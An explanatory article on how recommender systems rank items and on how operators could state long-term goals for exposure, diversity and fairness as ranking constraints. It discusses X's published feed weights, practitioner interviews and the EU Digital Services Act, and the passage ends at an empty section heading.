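# Expressing operators' goals for recommender systems as long-term ranking constraints

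## How a recommender ranks, and what exposure, diversity and fairness mean

A recommender system is software that selects items from a large collection and ranks them for a particular person. The items may be videos, songs, news articles, products, job adverts or posts from friends. A search engine also selects and ranks items, but it responds to a query, whereas a recommender usually relies only on the person's past behaviour and current context. The system's operator is whoever runs it, typically a company.

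Most recommenders order items by how likely the person is to click, watch, like or buy. Operators often have other goals too. *Ranking with Long-Term Constraints* (Brantley, Fang and colleagues, 2023) mentions a music service that wants at least half of the artists it serves to be local, on average, and a shopper who wants at least 30% of next month's purchases to be local products. Each of these is a long-term constraint, a requirement on a total over a whole period, so a single ranking may fall short as long as the total meets the requirement. How hard such a constraint is to impose depends a good deal on how the recommender builds each list.

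### From a catalogue to a list

A large catalogue holds millions or billions of items, too many for an operator to run its best model on all of them each time somebody opens an app. Recommenders therefore work in stages, with slower, more accurate models scoring fewer items at each stage. Meta (2023) described four stages for Explore, the part of Instagram where users discover new posts.

In the first stage, retrieval, several sources run in parallel, and each pulls hundreds of items from a pool of billions. Some follow a simple rule, such as fetching whatever is trending. Others use a "two-tower" model, in which one neural network turns the user into a list of numbers (a vector) and another does the same for the item. Training moves the two vectors closer together when the user is likely to engage with the item, so at request time the system fetches the items whose vectors are nearest to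 the user's. Meta can compute the item vectors ahead of time, so this step takes little computation. But neither network can use information about the user and the item together, which is usually the most informative kind.

Next, a light ranker predicts which of thousands of candidates the heavy ranker would put on top. The heavy ranker then takes the best 100 and predicts, for each, the probability that the user will take each of several actions. The numbers differ between companies. *Gryphon-v2* (Lipkina, Ulianova and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the streaming service Yandex Music, more than 15 sources produce about 10,000 candidates per request, and a preliminary ranker cuts them to 3,000 for the final ranker.

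A handful of probabilities per item is not yet an order. The ranking formula turns them into one score. Explore's has the form

$$\text{score} = w_{\text{click}}\,P(\text{click}) + w_{\text{like}}\,P(\text{like}) - w_{\text{see less}}\,P(\text{see less}) + \dots$$

where "see less" is the user's request for fewer posts of that sort, and the operator picks the weights. The social network X (2026) has published code for its main feed in which a model predicts fifteen actions, from liking a post to reporting it, and a weighted sum combines them, with negative weights for blocking, muting and reporting. While the model scores a post it cannot look at the other candidates. X chose this so that a post's score would stay the same whatever else was in the batch, but it also means that any wish about the list as a whole has to come in later.

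That later stage is re-ranking. Explore removes or demotes potentially harmful posts at this point and may apply rules such as not showing the same author twice in a row. X lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly. *E2E-GRec* (2025), summarising the usual industrial pipeline, assigns diversity, fairness and monetisation to re-ranking. But the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) says that at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, hundreds of competing goals from users, creators and the platform affect the system at various stages.

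Some newer systems fold the stages into one model. Kuaishou's generates recommendations directly and handled about a quarter of requests on its two main apps at the time of the report. Yandex Music ran an online test in which a single model replaced the entire cascade for 8% of eligible users, and total listening time rose by 1.62%. Even so, that model still sorted its candidates by a fixed weighted sum of predictions. The cascade may be on its way out; the ranking formula, at Yandex at least, survived it. (Lipkina's team did not measure what the switch did to artist diversity or to the concentration of exposure, which is rather typical of how such tests go.)

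### Utility and exposure

Once the system has made its predictions, each candidate $j$ has a relevance $r_j$. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) treats relevance as a probability, so a relevance of 0.77 means that 77% of the people who make this request would find the item relevant. In a deployed system, the output of the ranking formula serves as $r_j$.

People look at the top of a list more than at the bottom, so what a list is worth to the user depends on the order. The standard way to write this gives every position $k$ a weight $v_k$ and adds up relevance times weight:

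$$U = \sum_j r_j \, v_{\text{rank}(j)}$$

This is the utility of the ranking. The most common weights are those of discounted cumulative gain (DCG), $v_k = 1/\log_2(k+1)$. The first position then has weight 1, the second 0.63, the third 0.5 and the fourth 0.43. A common variant gives zero weight to every position below some cut-off.

If position weights fall from top to bottom, sorting by relevance gives the highest utility. When an item of relevance 0.5 sits directly above one of 0.7, swapping them adds 0.2 times the difference between the two position weights, which cannot be negative. Repeating such swaps puts any list in order of relevance without lowering its utility. Researchers in information retrieval have known this for decades as the Probability Ranking Principle, and it is why "predict, then sort" is a natural design.

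The same list looks different from the side of the items, or of the people who made them. What they receive is attention. The usual way to quantify it is the position-based model, which *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) calls foundational and still relevant. It splits the chance of a click into two factors:

$$P(\text{click}) = P(\text{user examines position } k) \times P(\text{item attracts this user})$$

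An item's exposure is the first factor alone, the probability $e_k$ that the user looks at the item's position. Ordinary logs don't record examination, so operators infer it from clicks. The split into two factors is also a simplification. *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence* (2026) found that in carousels, the rows of items common on streaming services, the chance of a click on an item the user had examined still varied with its position.

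The weights $v_k$ (value to the user) and $e_k$ (attention to the item) can differ, and Brantley and colleagues treat them separately. In simple cases, such as the following example, one set of weights works for both.

Three items compete for one list. A has relevance 0.8, B has 0.7 and C has 0.5. The first position carries weight 1, the second 0.5 and the third 0, as if the third lay below the edge of the screen. (Zero weight past a cut-off is a common assumption; *Equity vs. Equality* (2026) makes it too.) C belongs to a group that the operator wants to support, say small suppliers. Sorting by relevance puts A first, B second and C third, for a utility of

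$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0 = 1.15.$$

A gets exposure 1, B gets 0.5 and C gets none. Users never see C, though they would like it half the time if they did. The items' exposures add up to 1.5 however they are ranked, so any exposure C gains must come from A or B.

Better prediction would not help C, since the relevances in the example are already exact. The trouble lies in sorting, which can turn a small gap in relevance into a large gap in attention. Singh and Joachims illustrate this with six job applicants, three men with relevance 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 and three women with 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorted, the men take the top three places. Under the DCG weights their average exposure is 0.71 against the women's 0.39, for a difference in average relevance of 0.03. (The paper puts the shortfall at 30%. That fits the difference between the two averages; as a proportion it is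 nearer 45%.)

### Three notions of fairness between groups

If attention should not simply follow the sort order, what should it follow? De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, sort the literature's answers into three families. Let $G$ be a group of items, such as those from small suppliers, and let $t$ run over the requests in the period of interest. The group's exposure, impact and opportunity are then, up to scale,

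$$\text{Exposure}(G) = \sum_t \sum_{j \in G} e_{\text{rank}_t(j)}$$

$$\text{Impact}(G) = \sum_t \sum_{j \in G} r_{t,j}\, e_{\text{rank}_t(j)}$$

$$\text{Opportunity}(G) = \frac{\text{Exposure}(G)}{\sum_t \sum_{j \in G} r_{t,j}}$$

Exposure is the attention received, and impact is the engagement received, such as clicks or purchases. The formula gives the expected impact under the position-based model, but an operator can also count actual engagement. Opportunity is attention per unit of relevance. Each notion of fairness requires the corresponding quantity to be equal across groups, and each has a weaker form that only sets a minimum for that quantity.

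In the A, B, C example, the three definitions give C very different exposure if the same items compete in every request, with A and B as one group and C as the other. Equal exposure splits the available 1.5 evenly between the groups, so C should average 0.75 per list. Equal opportunity splits it in proportion to relevance, so C, which has 0.5 of the total relevance of 2.0, should average a quarter of the exposure, or 0.375. Equal impact requires the most exposure for C, about 0.9, because users engage with C less often when they see it and only extra exposure can make up for that.

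These three fairness goals can therefore conflict. If users prefer one group's items, equal exposure leads to unequal engagement. Equal impact then requires giving the less popular group more exposure. Equal opportunity allocates exposure by relevance, so exposure is unequal whenever the groups differ in total relevance.

Definitions also vary between papers. Singh and Joachims average exposure over the items in a group rather than summing it. Under their version of equal exposure, which they call demographic parity, C's exposure should match the average of A's and B's, so C would get 0.5 rather than 0.75. Their "disparate treatment" constraint is the same as equal opportunity, since the number of items cancels out. Their "disparate impact" constraint requires each group's clicks to be proportional to its relevance, so it differs from equal impact despite the similar name. A request for "fair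 exposure" is therefore ambiguous unless the operator gives a formula.

Singh and Joachims think the right notion of fairness depends on the application, and that seems correct. The standard complaint against equal exposure is that it ignores relevance. When Singh and Joachims lower the relevance of the three women in their example to 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, demographic parity still produces the same ranking, with roughly every second place going to someone almost no employer wants. Equal opportunity avoids this. But De Pasquale and colleagues point out that an unpopular item may be the only one that represents some viewpoint, in which case an operator worried about polarisation has reason to show it, and that creators who get too little exposure may leave. All three notions compare groups, so the top item within a group can still take most of the attention.

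### Diversity

Diversity concerns what one user sees. Divide the items into groups by topic or viewpoint, and a list is diverse if each group gets at least some minimum exposure in it:

$$\sum_{j \in G} e_{\text{rank}(j)} \ge \varepsilon \quad \text{for every group } G.$$

To require diversity across a user's history, an operator can sum the left-hand side over all the lists the user receives in a week or a month and raise the floor in proportion. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) contrasts a news recommender that checks each list on its own with one that looks at the mix over days or weeks. The second test is looser. If a reader gets only sport on Saturday and only politics on Monday, each list fails the first test, but together they meet the floor for both topics.

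Summing the same exposure over all users gives the group exposure of the previous section. Diversity and fairness are still different goals, even though both can be measured from this exposure. If half the users of a news site see only left-wing papers and the other half see only right-wing ones, the two sets of papers may have equal exposure while no reader sees any variety. According to Singh and Joachims, diversified ranking serves the user, for instance by hedging when the system is unsure what the user wants, whereas fairness gives the items their own claim to exposure, which may make the ranking less useful to the user.

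### Milliseconds and months

C's fair share in the example was 0.375, 0.75 or about 0.9, depending on the notion of fairness. No single list can give C any of these shares, because each position is worth 0, 0.5 or 1. C can reach its share only as an average over many lists.

The system, however, makes its lists one at a time and very fast. Meta (2026) allows under 100 milliseconds to narrow millions of posts to thousands before the main ranking begins. Kuaishou's recommender has to answer each request within 500 milliseconds while handling more than 400,000 requests per second. Most deployed recommenders are also what Stray and colleagues call "myopic", ranking by the user's predicted immediate response to the next list. But the goals cover weeks or months. Brantley and colleagues call this a "mismatch in time scales" and see it as one of the main obstacles to steering such platforms.

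The system can enforce a rule against showing one author twice in a row in the half-second available for ranking, because it can check the rule by looking at the list. It can't guarantee a group's share of exposure over a month in the same way, because that share depends mostly on requests that have yet to arrive. When the system ranks A, B and C, it has only the candidates for one request and, at best, a tally of what it has shown so far, so it can't tell whether C's group will end the month with its share.

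## How operators steer deployed systems, and why they lack a standard interface

An operator can push C up the list in several ways, all of which act on one request at a time. It can change the weights in the ranking formula, raise or lower the scores of particular items (which practitioners call boosts and demotions), apply rules at the re-ranking stage, or run experiments to see which settings do better. Outsiders seldom learn what values an operator has chosen, but X published its production settings in August 2026.

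### The weights X published

X's code is on GitHub at xai-org/x-algorithm. The first release came out on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), and gave the form of the weighted sum without the weights. A May update also left them out, but the 13 August update included them. Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like", 2026) lists the main weights, and a fuller table in a marketing agency's post, *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), matches them.

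| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Share by copying the link | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or send by direct message | 5 each |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that this particular viewer will take the action, and the number of people who have already taken it doesn't enter the sum. The claim that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5), which people were spreading within a day, is therefore wrong. X's developers added a note to the code on 14 August to explain how the weights work. Antipov relays that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so the report term in an average score is less than half the size of the like term.

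The agency's post cites a code comment in which X explains that the weights reflect both how much X values an action and how often people take it. So the weight of 20 for copying a link is partly a correction for rarity. If people copied links ten times as often, the same weight would count for ten times as much, and the feed would change without anyone deciding to change it.

X said in its May release notes, quoted in *X just open sourced its algorithm*, that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", but people still pick the weights. The same is true of research systems. In *SurvEval*, Yan and Li (2025) built a model at the finance company Intuit Credit Karma that scores whole lists by predicting how far a user will scroll and how much each item on the way is worth. The model learns nearly everything from data, but the weights that combine clicks, watch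 time and likes into "worth" are set by hand, and in the experiments they are all equal.

### Adjustments after the sum

X adjusts the weighted sum to produce the final score. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the August code, traces these adjustments, most of which affect who gets exposure.

One is the penalty for repeated authors. If a batch of candidates already contains $n$ higher-placed posts by the same author, the next one's score shrinks by the factor

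$$m_n = 0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.5^{\,n}$$

An author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third about 44% and the fourth 34%. The share never falls below 25%. A fourth post needs nearly three times the raw score of another author's first post to tie with it.

Another adjustment multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75, so such a post needs a third more predicted engagement to reach the same score. The same factor applies to replies and reposts from accounts the viewer does follow.

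To help small authors, X can also raise one post per request to roughly the score of the posts at positions 15 and 16. In August the post had to be under 24 hours old, with fewer than 1,000 impressions, from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers. Finally, a diversity step chooses a set of posts that score well but differ from one another. X sets the balance between the two at 0.65, on a scale from 0 (only variety matters) to 1 (only scores matter).

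All of this affects exposure, but none of it sets a specific amount. The share of a feed that goes to unfamiliar accounts, for example, depends not only on the 0.75 factor but also on how many of their posts the system retrieves and how well those posts score. The help for small authors comes closest to a goal, since it targets a position in the list and stops once a post has had 1,000 impressions. But that number only limits the help and doesn't guarantee a post will reach it. A post that has reached only 40 people after a day becomes too old for the scheme, and the system doesn't make up the shortfall later.

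The code that Twitter, now X, released in 2023 included functions that counted how often the feed served posts by certain groups of authors, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, an analysis by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. To manage a group's exposure, an operator needs both a count like this and a way to change the ranking when the count is too high or too low.

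### Tuning by experiment

Operators usually choose settings by experiment. In an A/B test, the operator gives a random sample of users the new setting, leaves the others on the old one, and compares metrics such as clicks and time spent, often over a week or two. The operator may also set guardrails, which are minimum values for secondary metrics, and abandon the change if any of these metrics falls below its minimum.

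Small changes take little engineering work. *Engagement Weight Calculator* documents that each weight in Twitter's earlier code was a named parameter with a default and bounds of −10,000 and 10,000, and that staff could change the weights without deploying new software. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* warned after the 2023 release that platforms change their weights frequently, so any published table becomes outdated.

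X has repeatedly changed the weight it gives to "not interested". Mick, a user who follows the releases, recorded the weight in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* as −43.2 in August, −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in December. The penalty grew by exactly 10% twice, then by about 1.5% and 5%. It looks as if someone was making small adjustments and watching the metrics, though X hasn't explained the changes.

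Over the same months, the weight on a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708. Only the ratios between weights affect the ranking, so the penalty should be measured in likes, and it fell from about 86 likes to 79. Anyone who tracked only the penalty's weight would have thought that X was getting stricter about unwanted posts.

YouTube and Facebook have automated some of this tuning, but the usual A/B test has two weaknesses when the goal is long-term. First, the test is short, whereas a supplier who gets too little exposure may take months to give up. Second, the two groups of users share the same suppliers. If an operator tests a boost for small suppliers on 5% of users, each supplier's total exposure barely changes, so the test can't show whether a full launch would persuade more of them to stay. It can show how much the boost reduces clicks, which biases the decision against the boost.

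### Why a weight is not a goal

Suppose the operator wants more exposure for C's group and adds 0.15 to C's score. C now has 0.65, B still has 0.7, and C stays third with no exposure. A week later the company retrains its prediction model on fresh data, and B's relevance comes out at 0.62. The same boost now puts C above B, and C's exposure jumps from 0 to 0.5, although nobody changed the goal. If another team then adds 0.05 to everything in B's category for its own reasons, B scores 0.67 and C's exposure falls back to 0.

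Even with the original scores, no constant boost could have given C its fair share of exposure, which equal opportunity set at 0.375. C gets 0 with any boost below 0.2, 0.5 with a boost between 0.2 and 0.3, and 1 with anything larger. The operator could reach 0.375 by applying a boost of 0.25 on three requests out of four. In a real catalogue, the gap between an item and its nearest rival differs from request to request, so average exposure changes more gradually as the boost grows. An operator can plot average exposure against the size of the boost and read off the value it needs, but the plot is valid only for the models, candidates and users that produced it.

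In economic terms, a boost fixes a price and lets the quantity vary, whereas a target (a level that some metric must reach by the end of a period) fixes the quantity, so the price has to vary. Moving C into second place adds 0.5 of exposure and lowers the user's utility by 0.10 before the retraining and by 0.06 after it. The price per unit of exposure therefore falls from 0.2 to 0.12. If the operator really values C's exposure at 0.15 per unit, it should refuse the first trade and accept the second, so the sudden jump is correct.

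So a weight is the right tool for an operator who knows how much a unit is worth, but few long-term goals are stated that way. The music service that wants half of its artists to be local has a target quantity and probably doesn't know what weight would achieve it.

X's treatment of replies shows another way a weight can fail to match a goal. For original posts between people who follow each other, X raises the weight on a predicted reply from 5 to 20. Presumably X wants conversation, but the formula rewards anything likely to draw a reply, including posts written only to provoke one. To correct for this, X introduced labels in November for posts that fish for replies. By December, according to Mick, the code was looking up those labels while building the feed, and according to X's description, a labelled post gets no credit for predicted replies. Mick could not confirm that the rule is live,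 because one switch isn't public.

### What practitioners say about fairness goals

Interviews are the best evidence of how people inside these companies handle a goal such as fair exposure, because code doesn't show it. For *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025), Yan, Harvey and colleagues conducted interviews in 2022 with 11 engineers and researchers who build recommenders at seven technology companies, each with more than a billion customers a year.

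The practitioners mostly invented their own metrics. They began with hypotheses about where unfairness might lie, wrote formulas to test them, and typically ended up with more than five new metrics per project, in addition to any they reused from earlier work. One practitioner who knew of relevant research still expected to devise and implement a formula from scratch because the problem was so specific to the domain. Half of the practitioners had trouble reusing their own companies' earlier metrics because nobody had documented what the old code was for.

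Scale made this harder, because fairness metrics are generally designed for a few groups and these systems have thousands, many with very little data. One participant called uniform treatment across all of them "nearly impossible". When groups' interests conflicted, there was no agreed way to decide between them. Another participant complained that there was no "compelling [standard operating procedure]" for such decisions. Even goals that didn't conflict competed for scarce staff time. Every participant spent 10% or less of the working week on fairness, and more than half on building and validating models.

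All seven companies had a dedicated fairness team, but it usually got involved only once a model was in online testing, and most participants could decide whether to act on its advice. They found it much easier to deal with the legal team, which got involved at the start, told them which data they must not use, and was clear when it refused something.

The difference probably comes partly from the kind of rule. An engineer can check before launch that a model doesn't use a forbidden feature, but the exposure a group receives depends on what users do after launch.

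Participants struggled even with goals that the law already defines, such as not discriminating between job candidates by race. They said they had no specific tools or standard methods for reaching a well-specified goal. One was also wary of applying published techniques to a live system, because a large drop in performance would be "a disaster".

Yan and colleagues compare their results with a series of interview studies by Jessie Smith and co-authors. Two of these studies involved people who work on recommenders, one at an unnamed commercial platform and one at a microlending platform. In both, competing stakeholders made it hard to choose a fairness metric. People at the commercial platform also got stuck on practical questions, such as whether to measure fairness over everything the system recommends or only over the top few positions. That choice alone determines whether C, in third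 place, counts as recommended.

The sample was small, with only eleven people, recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts, and the interviews are four years old. They also covered only fairness, and responsibility for an operator's other goals, such as diversity or local content, may be clearer. Still, the participants came from seven companies and described much the same improvised process.

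### Advertising already has an interface

Advertisers state long-term goals to ranking systems every day, often on the same platforms and in the same feeds that operators steer.

An advertiser typically enters a budget, a start and end date, an audience and perhaps a maximum price. The platform then spreads the budget over the campaign, which is called pacing. It commonly does this by scaling the advertiser's bids up or down, or by entering the advert in only some of the auctions for which it qualifies. If a 30-day campaign with a budget of $3,000 has spent $1,400 by the end of day 10, it is $400 ahead of an even schedule. The remaining $1,600 has to last 20 days, so the system lowers the bids until spending runs at about $80 a day. The advertiser never sees its competitors' bids and doesn't need to, because the pacing system, unlike the fixed boost for C, responds when the competition changes.

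An advertising budget is a maximum, which is easy to enforce because the platform can always stop showing the advert. Minimums are harder to enforce, but advertising has them too. In a guaranteed contract, a publisher promises a number of impressions by a certain date and owes the advertiser compensation if it falls short. This is very similar to a minimum level of exposure for a group of items over a month.

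Standard interfaces for long-term goals exist for paid items, so the claim that operators lack one holds only for the unpaid results that make up most of a feed.

### Why unpaid results have none

Disagreement over definitions is a real obstacle, as the three notions of fairness showed. An interface can't settle which definition an operator should want, but it could accept whichever one the operator picked. Disagreement also can't fully explain the lack of a standard interface, because the practitioners in the advertising case had legally defined goals and still had no tools.

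The coupling between pipeline stages matters more. On X, the system gathers a few thousand posts for a request, scores them and keeps 50. Visibility checks then drop some of those, and the user gets 35. The advertising system may reorder the unpaid posts so that adverts sit next to suitable ones, and if the user refreshes within three minutes, the feed may reuse the stored candidates. A boost in the ranker cannot help a group that retrieval never fetches, and a later stage can undo the ranker's changes. Anyone who promises a group 10% of exposure therefore needs some control over all of these steps. Advertising systems also have several stages, but a single system usually tracks the spending.

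Slow feedback only partly explains why operators lack a standard interface. It is a serious problem for goals such as keeping suppliers on the platform or limiting polarisation, where results take months to appear and have many causes. But an operator can estimate exposure from the positions it has just served, about as quickly as it can count an advertiser's impressions.

The remaining explanations are organisational and financial, and they are hard to separate. An advertiser pays for delivery, notices a shortfall and can take its budget elsewhere, whereas a small supplier in the unpaid results has no contract and often no way to know what share it got. The interviews suggest that staff inside the company get credit for other things. One participant accepted having little time for fairness because work on "important" metrics had more impact, and another saw no incentive to spend half the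 team's time on fairness. Outside evidence about X is consistent with this. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found that the feed put engagement ahead of everything else.

Commercial incentives are probably the main reason operators lack a standard interface for setting a share of exposure, since platforms have already solved a similar problem for paying customers. For slower goals, the technical difficulties would remain even if the incentives changed.

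### What the Digital Services Act requires

Regulation could supply the missing incentive. The EU's Digital Services Act has two articles specifically about recommenders. Article 27 requires online platforms, except those run by small companies, to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. The terms must include the most significant criteria, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options users have to change the parameters. If a platform offers several ways of ordering content, users must be able to switch between them easily. Article 38 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer, for each recommender, at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling, such as a chronological feed.

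Article 27 gives people information about how the system works, and Article 38 gives users a choice between systems. Neither lets a user, a supplier or a regulator specify what the result should be. A platform could publish every weight, offer a chronological feed and comply with both articles while giving C's group no exposure. The chronological feed would itself favour whoever posts most often.

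X's August release goes further than a general description of parameters, but the confusion over 468 likes shows how little outsiders can learn about outcomes even from exact weights. X said it wanted people to be able to judge "whether the system is fair", according to *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026). To judge that, they would need to know who received how much exposure. X has also said it will consider code changes from outsiders, according to *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* (Slashdot, 2026). An outsider could propose raising the factor for unfamiliar accounts from 0.75 to 0.8, but this would still be a change to a setting, with an unknown effect on the share of exposure those accounts receive.

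Articles 34 and 35 of the Act come closer. They require very large platforms to assess systemic risks at least once a year and to reduce them, and they list adapting the recommender as one of the possible measures. But they set no numerical level, and the platform makes the first choice of metric and remedy.

Laws that directly affect X's ranking code tend to appear there as rules about single posts. The August release contains a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections that removes certain posts from recommendations, and the system can apply it to each post separately. A legal settlement in the United States went further and held Meta to measured outcomes in the delivery of housing adverts, another case from advertising.

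## Writing an operator's goal as a constraint

An operator that wants small suppliers to receive a certain amount of attention this month needs a way to state that amount and let the system set the weights, as an advertiser does with a budget. Brantley and colleagues proposed a way to do this for unpaid results. The operator writes the goal as a constraint on a total, and an algorithm searches for the rankings that satisfy it with the least loss to users.

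### The constraint and its parts

Requests arrive one at a time, numbered from 1 to $T$. With request $t$ comes a context $x_t$, which covers the user, the candidates and their relevances, and the system responds with a ranking $a_t$. That ranking has a utility $u(a_t \mid x_t)$. It also makes some progress $c(a_t \mid x_t)$ towards the operator's goal, such as the exposure it gives to C's group. The problem is to

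$$\text{maximise } \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a_t \mid x_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{t=1}^{T} c(a_t \mid x_t) \ge \tau.$$

An operator with several goals writes one constraint for each.

The metric $c$ can be exposure or impact, such as clicks or purchases. The system can use the position-based model to compute any ranking's exposure before showing it, but it can measure clicks and purchases only afterwards, and only for the ranking the user saw. Brantley and colleagues design their algorithms for metrics that the system can compute in advance, so an impact goal has to use predicted clicks or purchases.

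The operator must also decide who counts. In the version that Brantley and colleagues work out in full, progress is a weighted sum of exposures,

$$c(a_t \mid x_t) = \sum_j W_{t,j}\, e_{\text{rank}_t(j)},$$

where $W_{t,j}$ is 1 for an item in the group and 0 for any other. The weight may also be a fraction or a negative number. Because it can change from request to request, it can pick out users as well as items. To count only the exposure of a job advert to women, for example, the operator gives the advert weight 1 when a woman makes the request and 0 otherwise.

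The target $\tau$ and the horizon $T$ belong together, because the target is a total. Equal opportunity gave C an exposure of 0.375 per list, which over 1,000 requests makes $\tau = 375$. Nothing in the constraint concerns timing, so the system may deliver all 375 in the first half of the period and none in the second. An operator that wants a steady flow needs several constraints with shorter horizons. ($T$ is also a number of requests rather than a date, so a target for "this month" involves a traffic forecast.)

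### What a missed target costs

A hard constraint allows no shortfall, and it may have no solution. C's exposure can't exceed 1 per list, so no system can reach a target of 1,200 in 1,000 requests. Even a reachable target may cost users more than the operator would accept. De Pasquale and colleagues think it more natural to treat fairness as a soft constraint, one that the system may miss at a price, and to judge it over a period rather than at every step. Brantley and colleagues do the same. They move the constraint into the objective:

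$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a_t \mid x_t) \;-\; \phi \left( \tau - \sum_{t=1}^{T} c(a_t \mid x_t) \right)_{+}$$

The bracket with the plus sign, known as a hinge, equals the shortfall if there is one and zero otherwise, so there is no reward for exceeding the target. The violation cost $\phi$ is the penalty, in units of utility, for each missing unit of progress.

In practice $\phi$ is the highest price the system will pay for a unit of progress. Suppose the list with A, B and C comes up 1,000 times and the operator wants equal exposure between the two groups, so $\tau = 750$. Moving C from third place to second costs 0.2 of utility per unit of exposure, as before. Moving C on to first place adds another 0.5 of exposure but costs 0.15 of utility, or 0.3 per unit. The best the system can do then depends on which of these prices $\phi$ exceeds:

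| Violation cost $\phi$ | C's total exposure | Shortfall | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 750 | 1,150 |
| 0.25 | 500 | 250 | 1,050 |
| 0.4 | 750 | 0 | 975 |

At 0.25 the system puts C second every time and incurs the penalty for the rest. The jumps come from repeating one list, as they did with the boost, and a real mix of requests would smooth them out. When Brantley and colleagues varied $\phi$ from 0.01 to 100 on video and television data, the constraint barely affected the rankings at the low end, while violations fell close to zero at the high end, where the soft constraint in effect became a hard one.

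An operator can therefore get a hard constraint by choosing a very large $\phi$, but then nothing limits how much users lose. Choosing a moderate $\phi$ is harder than choosing a target, and I suspect much harder for most operators.

Few people can say how much discounted relevance a unit of exposure is worth, and the answer changes whenever someone rescales the utility. If X had used its own score as the utility, raising the weight on a like from 0.5 to 0.708 would have made every violation penalty too small relative to the utility.

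The hinge also has a weakness when several goals compete. It adds up shortfalls, so if every goal has the same $\phi$, missing two targets by 50 each is penalised as much as meeting one and missing the other by 100. *Let the Agent Steer* (2026), which tunes ranking weights to raise sales under several constraints, squares each violation instead. The squares sum to 5,000 in the first case and 10,000 in the second, which pushes the system towards missing every goal slightly. An operator that regards one goal as a promise may prefer the hinge, with a larger $\phi$ on that goal.

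### Four goals in symbols

Brantley and colleagues list six goals that fit their framework. Four of them appear below, with invented numbers where the original has an X.

| Goal | Progress | Target $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| Local artists get at least half of this month's exposure | +0.5 per unit of exposure for a local artist, −0.5 for any other | 0 |
| User U gets at most 5 push messages a week, averaged over four weeks | −1 per message to U | −20 |
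| Total exposure to spam stays below 1,000 | −(probability that the item is spam) per unit of exposure | −1,000 |
| At least 30% of what U buys next month is local | +0.7 per local purchase, −0.3 per other purchase | 0 |

The first row expresses a share as a running balance. Local artists have received at least half of the exposure if and only if the balance is zero or more. This holds for any number of requests, so the operator can set the target without forecasting traffic.

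The minus signs in the second row turn a maximum into a minimum. Progress starts at 0, above the target, and can only fall, so the violation begins with the 21st message. The goal allows all 20 messages to arrive on one day. It also applies to only one person, so a service that offered it to ten million users would have to track ten million constraints.

The spam goal works even though nobody knows for certain which items are spam, as long as the filter is well calibrated. In a well-calibrated filter, about 5% of the items given a 5% chance of being spam really are spam, so twenty such items count as one spam item.

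For the purchasing goal, the system has to choose a ranking using the predicted probability of purchases instead of the purchases themselves. A user who buys nothing has a balance of zero, which meets the target, so hiding non-local products helps meet it as much as promoting local ones. The resulting loss of utility discourages this, but a careful operator would add a second constraint on the number of local purchases.

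### Interest rates and steering

Brantley and colleagues propose splitting the running of a platform into two layers. At the macro level, people watch slow metrics such as user satisfaction, polarisation or the number of suppliers, and choose interventions such as an exposure target. At the micro level, algorithms rank items for each request. The constraint is the interface between the layers, and the controller that enforces it hides the individual rankings from whoever set the target. Brantley and colleagues compare this to the Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates to influence the whole economy, and to a self-driving car, in which the command "turn left 10 degrees" hides the voltages sent to the steering motors.

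Their main argument for the split is that it makes learning easier. Exposure for small suppliers and the size of the supplier pool are each a single number, so estimating how the first affects the second should be far easier than estimating how millions of rankings affect the pool. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (Rastogi, Saito and Joachims, 2025) supports this with a numerical example. When fast feedback had already settled 49 of 50 parameters, learning the last one from slow feedback took about 98% fewer samples than learning all 50 from slow feedback.

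The steering comparison fits the controller's part of the job. Exposure, like the angle of a wheel, is easy to measure soon after the command, and the person who gives the command needn't know how the machinery carries it out. But a ten-degree turn is the same whichever motor makes it, whereas 10% of exposure can go to one small supplier or to a thousand. A system can meet a group target with the least loss of relevance by promoting the group's most relevant items, which may well belong to the few suppliers who were in no danger of leaving. The pool could then shrink even though the target was met. The exposure percentage is therefore a good summary only if the way the system distributes exposure within the group stays roughly the same.

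Interest rates are a looser match for exposure targets. An interest rate is a price, which makes it more like a boost, while an exposure target fixes a quantity. But both affect the final goal slowly and uncertainly, and people adapt to both. For example, guaranteeing exposure to small suppliers gives a large supplier a reason to split into several small ones.

Unlike a steering motor, a recommender retrains on the results of earlier commands. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised field experiment in which a temporary campaign, meant to promote social good, ended up making the platform more engaging. The recommender had learned from the behaviour that the campaign caused, and it kept serving different content after the campaign ended. So the separation is useful for giving commands and checking that the system carried them out, but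 an operator studying the upper layer can't assume that the lower one will stay the same.

### What a linear metric leaves out

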